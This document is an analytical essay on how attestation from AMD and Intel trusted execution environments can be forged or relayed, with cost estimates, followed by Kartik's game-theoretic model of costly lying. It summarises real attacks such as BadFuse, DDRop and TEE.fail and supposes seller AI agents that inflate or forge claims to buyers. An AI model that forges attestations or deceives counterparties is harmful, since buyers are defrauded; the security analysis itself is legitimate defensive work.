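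The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every generation with any form of AMD's TEE at the time. On the Zen 3 chip, Buhren and Krachenfels could compute the attestation key for every combination of firmware versions. As proof, they published signatures of their paper's title that anyone could verify with public keys from AMD's servers.

They stress that the attacked chip can be unrelated to the target. Someone could buy a processor solely to extract its keys and then use them against machines in other people's data centers. They conclude that remote attestation must be considered broken on all three generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. They attribute the underlying weakness to keys that depend on the firmware's version number rather than on what the firmware does. If the key depended on a hash of the firmware, an attacker's own firmware would receive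 only a useless key.

In 2026 Shen and Qin did the same to the Zen 3 server chips, EPYC Milan, without touching the hardware. They needed two attacks. The first, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how Milan decrypts firmware. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 bulletin without giving technical details. The attack let them run their own code on the secure processor, but only through an old firmware version. AMD had raised the version number in 2021, and its versioned keys worked as intended, so this code could sign only for the oldest version.

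The second attack, BadFuse, gets around that restriction. AMD had prevented firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from altering them. Shen and Qin found two ways to learn the seed by altering the fuses. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

AMD published a security brief on MilanLaunchy in May 2026. It replied that its internal expert saw no need to act on BadFuse, because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which depends on a vulnerability already disclosed. This is not very convincing, because MilanLaunchy will remain possible for good. The flaw sits in read-only memory that AMD can't change, and anyone who controls a Milan server can reinstall the old firmware.

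The first attack doesn't work on Zen 4 and Zen 5, which also check the firmware after decrypting it. Since AMD uses a different root key for each generation, a buyer's agent can refuse every attestation from Milan, but it would also turn away honest sellers who own Milan servers.

### Relaying a genuine attestation

A dishonest seller may not need to forge anything if it can pass off an honest machine's report as its own. The report includes the connection key to prevent this.

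This defense assumes that the private half of the connection key never leaves the machine. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examined what happens if someone outside has the key, either because it was supplied from outside while the machine was running or because a bug leaked it. A seller who has the key can answer the buyer in the honest machine's place and show the honest machine's report. Attacks that steal a program's own keys, such as Plundervolt, could therefore help a seller forge an attestation even though they don't yield an attestation key.

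Their study concerns attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange of messages in TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections. They modeled seven ways of tying a report to a connection in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and all seven allowed relays. Early in a handshake, the machine's identity hasn't been verified and the key that will encrypt the buyer's data doesn't exist yet. They recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can include a value derived from a secret that only the two ends of that connection share.

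Relay attacks affect software that companies offer for AI work. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems, which published warnings in March and July 2026 respectively. Privasys switched in September to attestation after the handshake, and an implementation by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, was archived. Sardar and colleagues considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system still vulnerable. Some flaws were simpler than a relay with a stolen key. Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD report whose field for the nonce and connection key was empty, so nothing tied the report to the connection.

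Sardar and colleagues note that the first of these flaws has a severity score of 7.5, while Fabricked and the worse of BreakFAST's two flaws score 5.9. They conclude that the connection is among the weakest parts of the system. But the scores are a poor guide for a buyer's agent, because an attack scores lower if the attacker must already control the machine, and a dishonest seller does control it. WireTap and TEE.fail have no score because Intel and AMD did not class them as vulnerabilities.

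What an attacker gains from a relay depends on who does the computing. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes an attacker who reads the client's secret request and then has the genuine service carry it out. In the example, the buyer would still get the $100 computation and lose only the privacy of the request. A seller that wants to cheat on quality would take only the attestation report from the genuine service and answer with its own cheap model.

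### Which forgeries need the attacked machine again

| Attack | Shown on | Access | What the forger gets | Machine needed again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, SGAxe | Intel SGX | Software | Attestation key | No |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical | Attestation key | No |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX | Physical | PCK, which certifies attestation keys | No |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX | Physical | Enclave memory, including keys | No |
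| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Usually brief physical | False measurement | Yes |
| DDRop | Intel TDX | Brief physical | False measurement | Yes |
| Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | False measurement | Yes |
| Voltage attack of 2021 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Physical | Root secret | No |
| BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan | Software | Root secret | No |
| Relay | Software that attests during the handshake | Network, sometimes a leaked connection key | Use of a genuine report | Yes, an honest one |

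A seller with a hundred servers would probably have to run DDRop or Mior on only one of them, not on all hundred as the last column suggests. A virtual machine fills in the report field that holds the nonce and connection key, and the seller can run any software in a tricked virtual machine. That machine could therefore request reports containing the connection keys of the other 99 servers. All hundred servers would then show valid attestations, as they would if the seller had stolen a key, and in both cases every attestation would name the same chip.

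Without a stolen key, the seller depends on one compromised machine. The forgeries end if it breaks down or if buyers start to demand a firmware version that closes the hole. With a stolen attestation key, the seller can keep forging after losing the machine, but not after buyers demand the update. With a stolen root seed, the seller can keep forging even after both.

### The dispute over physical access

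Intel and AMD answered most of the physical attacks by saying their TEEs were never meant to withstand them. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel declined to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. It says its memory encryption offers limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, if the attacker has physical access. It adds that receivers should know how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

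This position is defensible. AMD published the exclusion in 2020 and Intel in 2021, before the attacks. Encryption that resists interposers would be slower or limit the amount of protected memory. Most customers rent their machines from large cloud companies, and Buhren and Krachenfels grant that guards, access control and constant surveillance make it hard to tamper with a server in a modern data center. A TEE that stops only hackers and malicious software is still worth having for a customer who mainly fears those.

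De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. Their device requires only one brief period of physical access, which a technician or someone handling the server during shipping could have. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if whoever runs the chip can defeat the TEE with a small circuit board.

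The exclusion matters most when the prover owns the machine. A cloud company guards its servers against outsiders and has a reputation to lose, so customers can reasonably rely on its physical security. A seller that runs its own server has a reason to cheat and can work on the hardware unobserved for as long as it likes. Chuang and colleagues find this problem in blockchain networks, many of which let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a trusted attestation. BuilderNet, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, uses TDX so that its users need not trust the operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. A market in which AI agents buy computation from strangers would have the same problem.

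Renting from a guarded data center helps an honest seller only if the buyer can tell where the attestation came from. A dishonest seller could claim to use the same data center but sign with a key from a chip it bought itself. The ordinary checks show that a genuine chip holds the key, but they don't show where that chip is.

Owning the hardware also makes the software attacks easier. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which the owner already has but an outsider would first have to gain.

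In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a lab. This is only mildly reassuring, because when a buyer's agent accepts a good forgery, it has no failed check to report.

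## What a forgery costs

A seller who wants to issue false attestations pays a one-time forgery cost, F, to gain the ability. F includes equipment, a machine to attack, skill, time and sometimes access to somebody else's building. Each false attestation then has its own cost, c. For a seller who holds an attestation key, c is close to zero, because signing takes a fraction of a second whether the attestation is true or false. In an attack like DDRop, the compromised chip has to sign every forgery itself, so c is slightly higher because the seller has to keep one server running.

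### The published figures

Chuang and colleagues' equipment for tapping a server's memory cost under $1,000. They used second-hand instruments, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the memory traffic with an outdated logic analyzer meant for other work. WireTap cost about the same, according to The Hacker News, which puts Battering RAM at under $50. Defenders of TEEs used to argue that physical attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for memory-tapping equipment, which they consider far too high.

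The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and WireTap under 45, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives the same figure for WireTap. These times presumably exclude building and testing the equipment.

De Meulemeester and colleagues published a parts list for DDRop: $75 for the interposer, $44 for a controller board and its components, and $40 for an off-the-shelf microcontroller. The total of $159 is the price per device in a batch of ten and excludes research and assembly.

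| Attack | Published figures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 in equipment | The server; the work of getting from memory access to a key |
| WireTap | About $1,000 in equipment; under 45 minutes | The server; building and testing the equipment |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 in equipment; about 15 minutes | A server with at least eight memory modules; changes to its operating system |
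| DDRop | $159 in parts; minutes to install | The server; research; assembly |
| Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior | No special hardware | Control of a suitable AMD server; finding the flaw |
| BadFuse | No special hardware | An EPYC Milan server, whose processor the attack may spoil; finding the flaws |

Labor is probably the largest omitted cost. Intel's server chips enable SGX and TDX only when at least eight memory modules are installed, but Chuang and colleagues could monitor only one memory channel at a time. They had to work out which module stores which address, alter the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored module, and force the processor to fetch it from there instead of from its caches. Few people can do this, and hiring one would cost more than $1,000.

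BadFuse requires time rather than equipment. In one of the two methods that Shen and Qin describe, the attacker recovers the 256-bit root seed one bit at a time by trying to burn each bit's fuse, restarting the machine from cold, and checking whether the attestation key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. At an assumed five minutes per restart, this takes about 21 hours. Burning a fuse is permanent, so the processor presumably ends up with a seed of all ones and can no longer sign with the key that AMD certified. The forger keeps a copy of the original seed but loses a processor that could have attested honestly.

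The figures also leave out the cost of physical access. A seller who owns the server pays nothing for it. In a large cloud company's data center, someone would have to get the equipment past the guards, install it on a live machine and retrieve the data. *Physical integrity* points out that each step involves people who could reveal the attack. Bribing them might cost far more than the interposer. A seller who signs with a key from its own chip avoids this cost, unless buyers check where the chip is.

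A government may not need any equipment. *Physical integrity* reports that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are demands for records that forbid the recipient to mention them. *Physical integrity* speculates that such a letter could make a chip manufacturer hand over signing keys. If so, F for that government would be mostly legal work.

### The cost relative to the stake

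Whether $1,000 is a lot depends on what the seller can gain. The stake, S, is the difference between what a buyer pays a seller it takes for the best type and what it pays one it takes for the worst, in one deal. In the running example, S is $100. The relative forgery cost, φ, is the expected cost of one false attestation divided by the stake:

φ = (F/N + c + πL) / S

Here N is the number of false attestations over which the seller spreads the forgery cost, π is the chance that any one of them gets the seller caught, and L is what the seller loses if caught. Suppose for now that buyers believe every attestation. If φ is above 1, forging loses money even for the worst seller. If φ is 0.3, forging costs the worst seller 30 cents for every dollar it gains.

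In the following calculation, only the $1,000 for equipment is a published figure. Adding an assumed $5,000 for a used server and 140 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour brings F to $20,000. The calculation also assumes that c is $1, the chance π of being caught in each deal is 1 percent, and the loss L if caught is $10,000, so πL is $100. The table also shows φ for someone who already has the server and the skill and pays only for the equipment.

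| Stake | F | φ for one deal | φ for a hundred deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20,000 | 20.1 | 0.30 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

For a single $1,000 deal, an attestation is about as good as hard evidence, since a forgery costs 20 times what it brings in. Over repeated deals of that size, forging becomes profitable at the 23rd, so it is a good investment over a hundred. For a single million-dollar deal, the exact value of F hardly matters, since φ would have been 0.17 even at the old estimate of $170,000. The fall in equipment prices made the most difference to repeated deals of moderate size. At $170,000, a hundred forgeries at a stake of $1,000 would have had a φ of 1.8 and lost money.

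AI agents are likely to make many small deals, so N could be large. As N grows, F/N approaches zero and φ approaches (c + πL)/S. The deterrent is then the chance of being caught and the loss that follows. In the running example, the stake is $100 and the assumed values of c and πL add up to $101, so forging doesn't pay however many deals the seller makes. If the seller can close its account and open another under a new name, it has nothing to lose (L = 0), and forging pays after 203 deals, which an automated seller might complete in an afternoon.

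The assumed loss of $10,000 is probably too low for a seller of million-dollar computations, whose customers would sue. But with a 1 percent chance of being caught, the loss L would have to be about $100 million to bring φ up to 1 at that stake.

A seller who plans a hundred forgeries may not get to make them all. If being caught ends the scheme, the expected number at π = 1% is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 63. With F at $20,000 and a stake of $1,000, using 63 instead of 100 raises φ from 0.30 to 0.42. The formula still holds exactly if N is the expected number of forgeries, not the planned number.

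The value of π is the hardest to estimate, because a good forgery passes every check on the attestation. Buyers would have to notice something else, such as poor output or one chip attesting for too many servers. Someone inspecting the machine might notice the equipment used for the forgery, but nobody is likely to inspect a server in the seller's own office. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that earlier interposers for DDR5 were easier to detect because they were bulky and had to slow down the memory, while theirs is compact and runs at full speed.

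### How the cost moves over time

Publishing an attack lowers F because the team that finds it pays for months of research, and later forgers can download the result. De Meulemeester and colleagues released their board designs and firmware, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also mentions the attack code. Shen and Qin released a complete exploit. The project page *Mior* (2026) links to source code, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that the TEE.fail researchers released their interposer schematics. Cost figures that exclude research are therefore far too low for the first forger, but much more accurate for later ones.

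Patches raise F as long as buyers can tell who has installed them. For example, researchers found that an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode onto AMD's processors. AMD issued a fix and made it visible in the attestation report, so buyers can refuse machines without it, and a forger then needs a new flaw. Researchers disclosed new software attacks on AMD's chips in April, May and November 2026, so F for SEV-SNP has recently gone up and down repeatedly. It jumps when buyers start to demand a fix and drops when someone finds the next flaw. It drops first for whoever finds the flaw, and buyers learn of the drop only when someone publishes the flaw.

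Revocation affects N instead. When a manufacturer or a group of buyers blacklists a stolen key, the forger loses the key but keeps the equipment and skill. With the figures above, a replacement server costs $5,000. If each key survives 50 deals, replacements add $100 to the cost of every forgery. That is enough to protect the $100 computation, but it adds only 0.1 to φ at a stake of $1,000.

On Intel's servers, the forger might not need another machine. According to *Physical integrity*, a factory reset gives a server a new platform identity, which helps an honest owner recover from a theft. A dishonest owner could also reset the machine, register it again and copy the new key in another 15 minutes. Intel could prevent this by refusing to register the same processors twice, but it would then also turn away honest owners with a good reason to reset.

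Patches and revocation don't help much when the flaw is in the hardware, as with TEE.fail and Milan's read-only memory. The forgery cost F will probably keep falling for the affected chips, because used servers get cheaper with age. F becomes irrelevant only when buyers refuse the whole generation of chips.

### What AI models change

AI models could lower one component of F, the skilled labor. Shen and Qin began by searching AMD's old security bulletins for a flaw they could use. Most of the bulletins give no technical details, so they had to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn what had been wrong. AI models can probably do a growing share of this slow work because it is done with code, unlike soldering an interposer.

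If AI cut the assumed 140 hours of work by 90 percent, F would fall from $20,000 to $7,400. For a hundred deals at a stake of $1,000, φ would fall from 0.30 to about 0.18, but for a single deal it would still be 7.5. On these figures, cheaper labor would make a profitable forgery more profitable but wouldn't make a one-off forgery worthwhile. AI may have a larger effect on the sawtooth, because attackers could use it to find the next flaw sooner after each patch. Manufacturers can run the same models on their own firmware before they ship it, but that doesn't fix flaws in hardware they have already sold.

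### Whether a bigger lie costs more

AMD's versioned keys were meant to make the cost of a forgery depend on the lie. A forger who breaks into old firmware pays F to sign as that version, but can't sign as a newer one at any price. This is the most useful kind of dependence because it rules out the lie that buyers would accept, which is that the firmware is newer than it is.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes Shen and Qin's first attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021. That answer was reasonable while some claims about the firmware cost more to forge than others, but they have all cost the same since Shen and Qin extracted the root seed.

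The cost of forging a claim about quality does not depend on the quality claimed. Versioned keys limit which firmware a forger can claim, but not which measurement. A seller of the lowest type who can sign as an acceptable firmware version pays F/N + c to pass for t = 0.5 and the same to pass for t = 1, because the two forgeries differ only in the bits of the program's hash.

The expected penalty, πL, tends to rise with the size of the lie because bigger lies are more likely to be caught, even though the price of the forged signature stays the same. Cai and colleagues found it very hard to tell a model's output from that of a quantized copy, so a seller who makes that substitution runs little risk. But a seller whose output is no better than what the buyer could get for free will probably be caught. On a forger's first deal, F is by far the largest cost, so a small lie costs about as much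 as a big one. By the thousandth deal, F/N has fallen to $20 on the assumed figures, and most of the cost is the expected penalty, which grows with the exaggeration.

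## Kartik's model: when a bigger lie costs more

Kartik worked out what a receiver can still learn when provers can inflate their claims but pay more for bigger lies.

### The prover, the receiver and the price of a lie

The receiver knows how likely each type t is, but not which type the prover has. The prover sends a message with the literal meaning "my type is x". The receiver then chooses an action a. In the running example, a is the price as a fraction of $100, so a = 0.5 means $50.

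A prover of type t who claims x incurs a cost of kC(x, t), where the lying cost k scales the whole function. The cost is lowest when the claim is true, and each further step away from the truth adds more than the step before. At k = 0, no claim has a cost and the game is cheap talk.

Such costs can arise in several ways. An auditor may check some claims afterwards and fine the liars. If the chance of an audit is fixed and the fines grow faster than the lies, the expected cost has the shape that Kartik assumes. Faking evidence also takes work. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives the example of a sales agent whose forecast departs from his data. He has to adjust numbers throughout the report to keep it consistent, which takes longer the further he strays from the data. Some people also dislike lying, and for them that discomfort is a cost.

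To get exact results, Kartik makes all types equally likely and uses squares for the payoffs:

receiver's payoff = −(a − t)²

prover's payoff = −(a − t − b)² − k(x − t)²

The receiver does best when a equals its estimate of t, just as competing buyers pay what they expect the computation to be worth. The prover would like a to equal t + b, so b measures its bias. (Kartik's text has a minus sign in front of (x − t)² where it defines the cost, but this must be a slip, because his later equations treat lying as costly.)

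The calculations below use b = 1 unless otherwise stated. Even the worst seller then wants a price of $100, so every seller prefers a higher price to a lower one. The worst seller's payoff is −1 if buyers know its quality and 0 if they pay it $100, so it gains 1 by passing for the best seller. The claim x = 1 costs it k, so k is the relative forgery cost φ of the biggest possible lie, and at k = 1 that lie costs as much as it would gain the seller if buyers believed it.

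### Why almost every seller exaggerates

Suppose every seller told the truth and buyers believed them all. A seller that overstated its quality by d would gain 2d − d² from the higher price and pay kd² for the lie. At k = 4, an overstatement of 0.01 brings in about 0.02 and costs 0.0004. Lying is profitable for any d below 2/(1 + k), so a higher k shrinks the range of profitable lies but never eliminates it. Universal honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium.

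Buyers know this and discount what they hear, so sellers have to inflate their claims just to get the price they deserve. Let ρ(t) be the claim that type t makes, and suppose that each type makes a different claim, so buyers can work out t. A seller of type t that copies the claim of type s gets the price s, and its payoff is

−(s − t − b)² − k(ρ(s) − t)²

In equilibrium, copying nobody (s = t) must be the best choice, so the derivative with respect to s must be zero there. This gives 2b − 2k(ρ(t) − t)ρ′(t) = 0, or

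ρ′(t) = b / (k(ρ(t) − t))

The slope ρ′ is the rate at which claims rise with quality. Every seller is tempted to pass for a slightly better one, and only the extra lying cost deters it. Near the truth, a slightly bigger lie adds almost nothing to that cost, so claims have to rise steeply with quality to deter imitation. When claims are well above the truth, the same increase adds more to the cost, so a smaller slope is enough.

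The worst seller has nobody below it to stand apart from, so it honestly claims 0. Starting there, the solution is

ρ(t) − t = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kρ(t)/b))

The exaggeration on the left begins at zero and grows toward b/k, which is 0.25 at k = 4.

At that lying cost, a seller with t = 0.5 claims 0.74. Buyers run the formula backward and pay $50, so the lie deceives nobody, but it still costs the seller 4 × 0.237², or about 0.22. An honest seller would avoid that cost, but buyers who heard "0.5" would run the same formula and pay only $28. If all sellers could agree to stop exaggerating, each one that now inflates its claim would keep its price and save the lying cost, but a seller that stopped alone would get a lower price.

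### Where the claims run out

Sellers near the top have a problem that those in the middle don't. To stand apart, they must claim more than they have, and nobody can claim more than 1. Setting ρ = 1 in the solution gives the highest type that could separate:

1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

At k = 4 the limit is 0.75, so a seller above 0.75 has no claim left that would set it apart from the sellers below. The limit rises with k but always stays below 1. Kartik proves that in his general model, too, no equilibrium in which better types make higher claims separates every type.

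He therefore studies equilibria in which low types separate, each with its own inflated claim, and high types pool on the highest claim. The pool starts below the limit. With a single pool, the seller at its edge must be indifferent between two options. It can make its own claim ρ(t) and get the price t, or it can claim 1 and get the average value of the pool, (1 + t)/2. Its gain from the better price must equal the extra cost of the bigger lie:

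b² − ((1 − t)/2 − b)² = k((1 − t)² − (ρ(t) − t)²)

Solving this for several values of k gives the following results.

| Lying cost k | Sellers that separate | Highest claim below 1 | Price for the claim "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | None | None | $50 |
| 1 | Below 0.09 | 0.45 | $54 |
| 2 | Below 0.35 | 0.74 | $68 |
| 4 | Below 0.62 | 0.86 | $81 |
| 10 | Below 0.84 | 0.94 | $92 |

At k = 4, a seller with t = 0.65 could still separate, but it would get $65 instead of the $81 it gets in the pool. The best seller also gets $81. It is the only seller in the pool whose claim is literally true, and it loses $19 because buyers can't tell it from the others. The pool's computations are worth $81 on average, so buyers don't overpay on average. No seller claims anything between 0.86 and 1. Kartik assumes that buyers would attribute such a claim to a seller at the edge of the pool and pay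 $62.

In the first row, where k = 0.75, claims reveal nothing even though the biggest lie costs three quarters of what it would earn from a buyer who believed it. If everyone claims 1, the price is $50, which raises the worst seller's payoff from −1 to −0.25, and that gain of 0.75 covers the cost of the lie. In general, claims reveal nothing when b is at least k + 1/4.

These thresholds depend on the squared payoffs, which make the first dollar of overpayment worth more to the seller than the last, whereas each dollar adds equally to a company's profit. If the seller's payoff is instead the price minus the lying cost, so that a lie of size d costs 100kd² dollars, the same method shows that buyers learn more from claims. Claims then reveal nothing only up to k = 0.5, where the biggest lie costs $50 and pooled sellers are paid $50. Sellers below about 0.30 separate at k = 1, and those below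 about 0.80 at k = 4.

Kartik's game may have other equilibria. He defends his choice with two rules. A receiver should attribute a claim that nobody was expected to make to the type most willing to make it, and receivers must never respond less favorably to a higher claim. Any equilibrium that meets these conditions has the form described here, except possibly for what the single type at the edge of the pool does. The first rule seems reasonable for human buyers. It is an open question whether software agents would settle on the same equilibrium, since that depends on how their designers or their training fixed their response to claims they have never seen.

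### Provers who want only a little more

When the bias is small, the top of the range can contain several pools. Sellers in all of these pools make the highest claim, which costs a given seller the same whichever pool it joins. Sellers in different pools add different free remarks, which let the receiver tell the pools apart. Kartik's model allows this because many messages can share one literal meaning. For instance, a firm can publish inflated earnings and add an explanation that costs nothing. When k is very small, almost everything the receiver learns comes from these remarks, and the result is close to Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk.

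A modest lying cost can make asking for information better than delegating the decision. Suppose a buyer's agent needs to know the size t of the model a query requires. The seller's agent knows t but wants to run a model 0.1 larger, because it bills more for bigger ones. If the buyer's agent lets the seller's agent decide, the squared error is b², or 0.01. If it asks instead and claims are free, the average squared error is higher, at about 0.031. With a lying cost, the error from asking falls to about 0.0045 at k = 0.25 and about 0.0002 at k = 1.

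Kartik proved that a decision-maker does better by asking than by delegating when k is at least 0.25 and the bias is below 3/16. His numerical results extend this to every bias. Earlier work had found that with cheap talk, the decision-maker should delegate whenever the bias is small, so a moderate cost of lying reverses that advice.

### Silence, and the path from cheap talk to unraveling

In the model so far, the prover has to claim something. Kartik adds the option of silence, which costs nothing, and assumes that the prover always wants to look as good as possible. If receivers treat a silent prover as the lowest type, no prover gains by staying silent, because telling the truth is also free and never brings a worse response than silence. The equilibrium with inflated claims therefore still holds unchanged.

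The two classic results are limiting cases of this model. As k approaches zero, every type claims to be the best and the receiver learns nothing, as in cheap talk. As k grows without limit, the pool at the top shrinks toward nothing and each claim approaches the truth, as in unraveling with hard evidence. For values of k in between, receivers still treat silence as bad news, but they also have to discount what provers claim.

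The model also covers vague claims, such as a seller attesting only that its model is one of several on a list. Kartik suggests measuring the size of such a lie by the distance from the truth to the nearest type that the claim allows. "At least 0.6" would be true for a seller at 0.7 and a lie of size 0.1 for a seller at 0.5. Receivers respond as they would to the lowest type the claim allows, much like the customers of Grossman's apple seller, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

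Like the unraveling argument, this extension assumes that every prover can state its true type for free, which a seller without a TEE can't do.

### Types without an upper limit

The pool exists because claims cannot exceed 1. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, remove that limit and find an equilibrium in which every type separates, for any lying cost above zero. With the squared payoffs, type t claims at most t + b/k, and the exaggeration approaches b/k as t rises. If b is 1 and k is 0.1, high-quality sellers overstate their quality by almost 10. Buyers subtract the exaggeration and learn each seller's exact quality.

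A small lying cost is enough because lies can grow until exaggerating further would sharply reduce the seller's payoff. But sellers lose a lot of payoff this way when k is low. With k = 0.1, an exaggeration of 10 lowers the seller's payoff by 0.1 × 10², or 10 units, and reveals the same information as an honest statement, which has no lying cost.

An attestation of quality has a ceiling, because it identifies a program and buyers know which program is the best on the market. Some other facts have no ceiling, such as the number of hours a computation ran or the number of processors it used. Where there is a ceiling, a higher one is better for buyers than a lower one. Kartik and colleagues note that as the range of types grows, the pool at the top becomes small relative to the whole range. Buyers would learn more from an inflated processor count than from an inflated model name, provided each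 further exaggeration cost the seller more.

### Agents that accept any valid signature

Many programs that check attestations return either "valid" or "not valid". A buyer's agent that relies on such a program may take every valid attestation at face value. Economists call such receivers credulous or naive, and Kartik shows that their presence can have the same effect as a cost of lying.

Suppose messages are free, but a share α of receivers is credulous and acts on the literal claim x. The remaining receivers interpret claims correctly and respond with a. If U(a, t) is the prover's payoff when a receiver responds with a, its average payoff is

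(1 − α)U(a, t) + αU(x, t)

Dividing by 1 − α turns this into U(a, t) − kC(x, t), with k = α/(1 − α) and C(x, t) = −U(x, t). If half of all receivers are credulous, k is 1, and if four fifths are, k is 4. The prover behaves as if lying were costly because a credulous receiver may believe too much.

Suppose, for example, that a seller can handle 100 requests a minute but would like buyers to send 110, because it profits from running slightly overloaded. If half the buyers are credulous, the seller claims a capacity of about 120 under the formula of Kartik and colleagues. Skeptical buyers recognize that the claim is inflated and send 100. Credulous buyers send 120, which is already more than the seller wants, so it doesn't claim a higher capacity for fear of receiving still more requests.

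In this formula, the claim exceeds the truth by b/α, so the lie grows as credulous receivers become rarer. If only a tenth of buyers were credulous, the seller would claim about 200, and the credulous buyers would send it twice what it could handle. Educating most buyers would therefore leave the remaining credulous ones worse off. Kartik and colleagues add that no receiver needs to be credulous, because it is enough for the prover to believe that one might be.

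The effect disappears when sellers want the highest possible price, because no seller fears that a buyer will pay too much. In Kartik's formula, the cost from credulous receivers is lowest at the claim t + b, rather than at the truth. With b = 1, every seller's lowest-cost claim is therefore 1, the top of the range. All sellers make that claim, so skeptical buyers learn nothing, even if four fifths of buyers are credulous. An ordinary lying cost of k = 4 would separate all sellers below 0.62.

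In such a market, a buyer's agent coded to accept any valid signature would be willing to pay up to $100 for computations worth $50 on average, so it would outbid skeptical agents for every attestation to t = 1. This would also increase the reward for forging. A few gullible agents might keep forgery profitable after everyone else had stopped trusting attestations.

### What people do in the laboratory

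De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested several theories of communication against each other. In each game, a sender learned a type between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely, and sent a receiver a number on the same scale. The receiver then chose an action, also between 0 and 10. Receivers did best by matching the type, while senders wanted the action to exceed it by a bias b, which varied. Senders could lie for free, and could also burn money in front of the receiver to make a claim more credible.

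If lying had no cost, free messages could reveal little. At b = 1, the receiver could learn from them at most whether the type was below or above 3. The sender could reveal every type exactly by burning money, but type t would have to burn 2bt, which is 20 for the highest type at b = 1.

Senders mostly relied on free messages, which were more informative than cheap-talk theory allows. When b was larger, communication through free messages tended to break down and high types began to burn money, though far less than full separation required. De Haan and colleagues used maximum likelihood to compare how probable each theory made the observed choices. Kartik's model with lying costs fitted best, although it doesn't explain why senders burned money.

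They also describe a combined equilibrium that separates all types. Low types make inflated claims as before, while types with no higher claims left to use make the highest claim and also burn money. With types from 0 to 1, b = 1 and k = 4, the highest-quality seller would have to burn about 0.49. In the pool, it loses only about 0.42 relative to its payoff if buyers knew its quality. Full separation would be good for buyers but slightly worse for the highest-quality seller, which may help explain why people burn so little.

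This experiment had no fines for lying, so any lying cost came from the senders' own reluctance. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) studied that reluctance without a receiver who could be misled. Each participant drew a random number, reported any number they chose, and earned an amount that depended only on the report. The most common lie was to report the highest number, but some people told partial lies, reporting a number between the one they drew and the highest. Partial lies were more common when the experimenter couldn't see the number drawn.

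The last finding fits poorly with Kartik's cost function, which depends only on the truth and the claim, because an observer's presence changes neither. People seem to care about looking honest as well as being honest, and Kartik leaves such costs to later research. We can infer little from this evidence about the size of k for AI agents, because an agent has an aversion to lying only if its training or instructions produced one, and a seller who intends to cheat can pick an agent without it. The experiments are better evidence of how claims and discounts work once a cost exists.

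### Where the cost assumption fits attestation

The assumption that a bigger lie costs more fits best after the sale, because a bigger lie is easier to detect and entitles the buyer to more compensation. Suppose the biggest lie, of size 1, has a 20 percent chance of being caught and carries damages of $500, and that both figures shrink in proportion for smaller lies. The expected penalty for a lie of size d is then 0.2d × $500d, or $100d². This is Kartik's cost with k = 1 if the seller's payoff is money. Sellers below about 0.30 would separate. If damages for the biggest lie fell to $250, attestations would reveal nothing.

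Sellers risk little by telling small lies about AI models, as Kartik's cost function requires, because buyers can hardly detect a quantized copy. Buyers should probably expect slight exaggeration in most attestations from sellers who can forge them, even where large lies are risky.

Kartik's types form a continuum, but real quality comes in grades. Suppose again that the seller's payoff is money and that only three grades exist, worth $0, $50 and $100. The smallest possible lie then covers half the scale. It gains $50 and costs 25k dollars, so at k = 2 or above all three sellers can attest honestly, buyers can believe them, and the pool at the top disappears. Buyers would benefit if the market offered a few clearly different models, because each intermediate version that a seller could pass off as the next one up brings Kartik's exaggeration back.

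Buyers also have to know k to run the formula backward, and an unpublished flaw can lower k without their knowledge. With the squared payoffs again, suppose buyers believe k is 4, but it has fallen to 1 for one worthless seller. That seller does best to claim 0.58, and buyers pay it about $35. Buyers in Kartik's model avoid systematic deception because t is the only thing they don't know.

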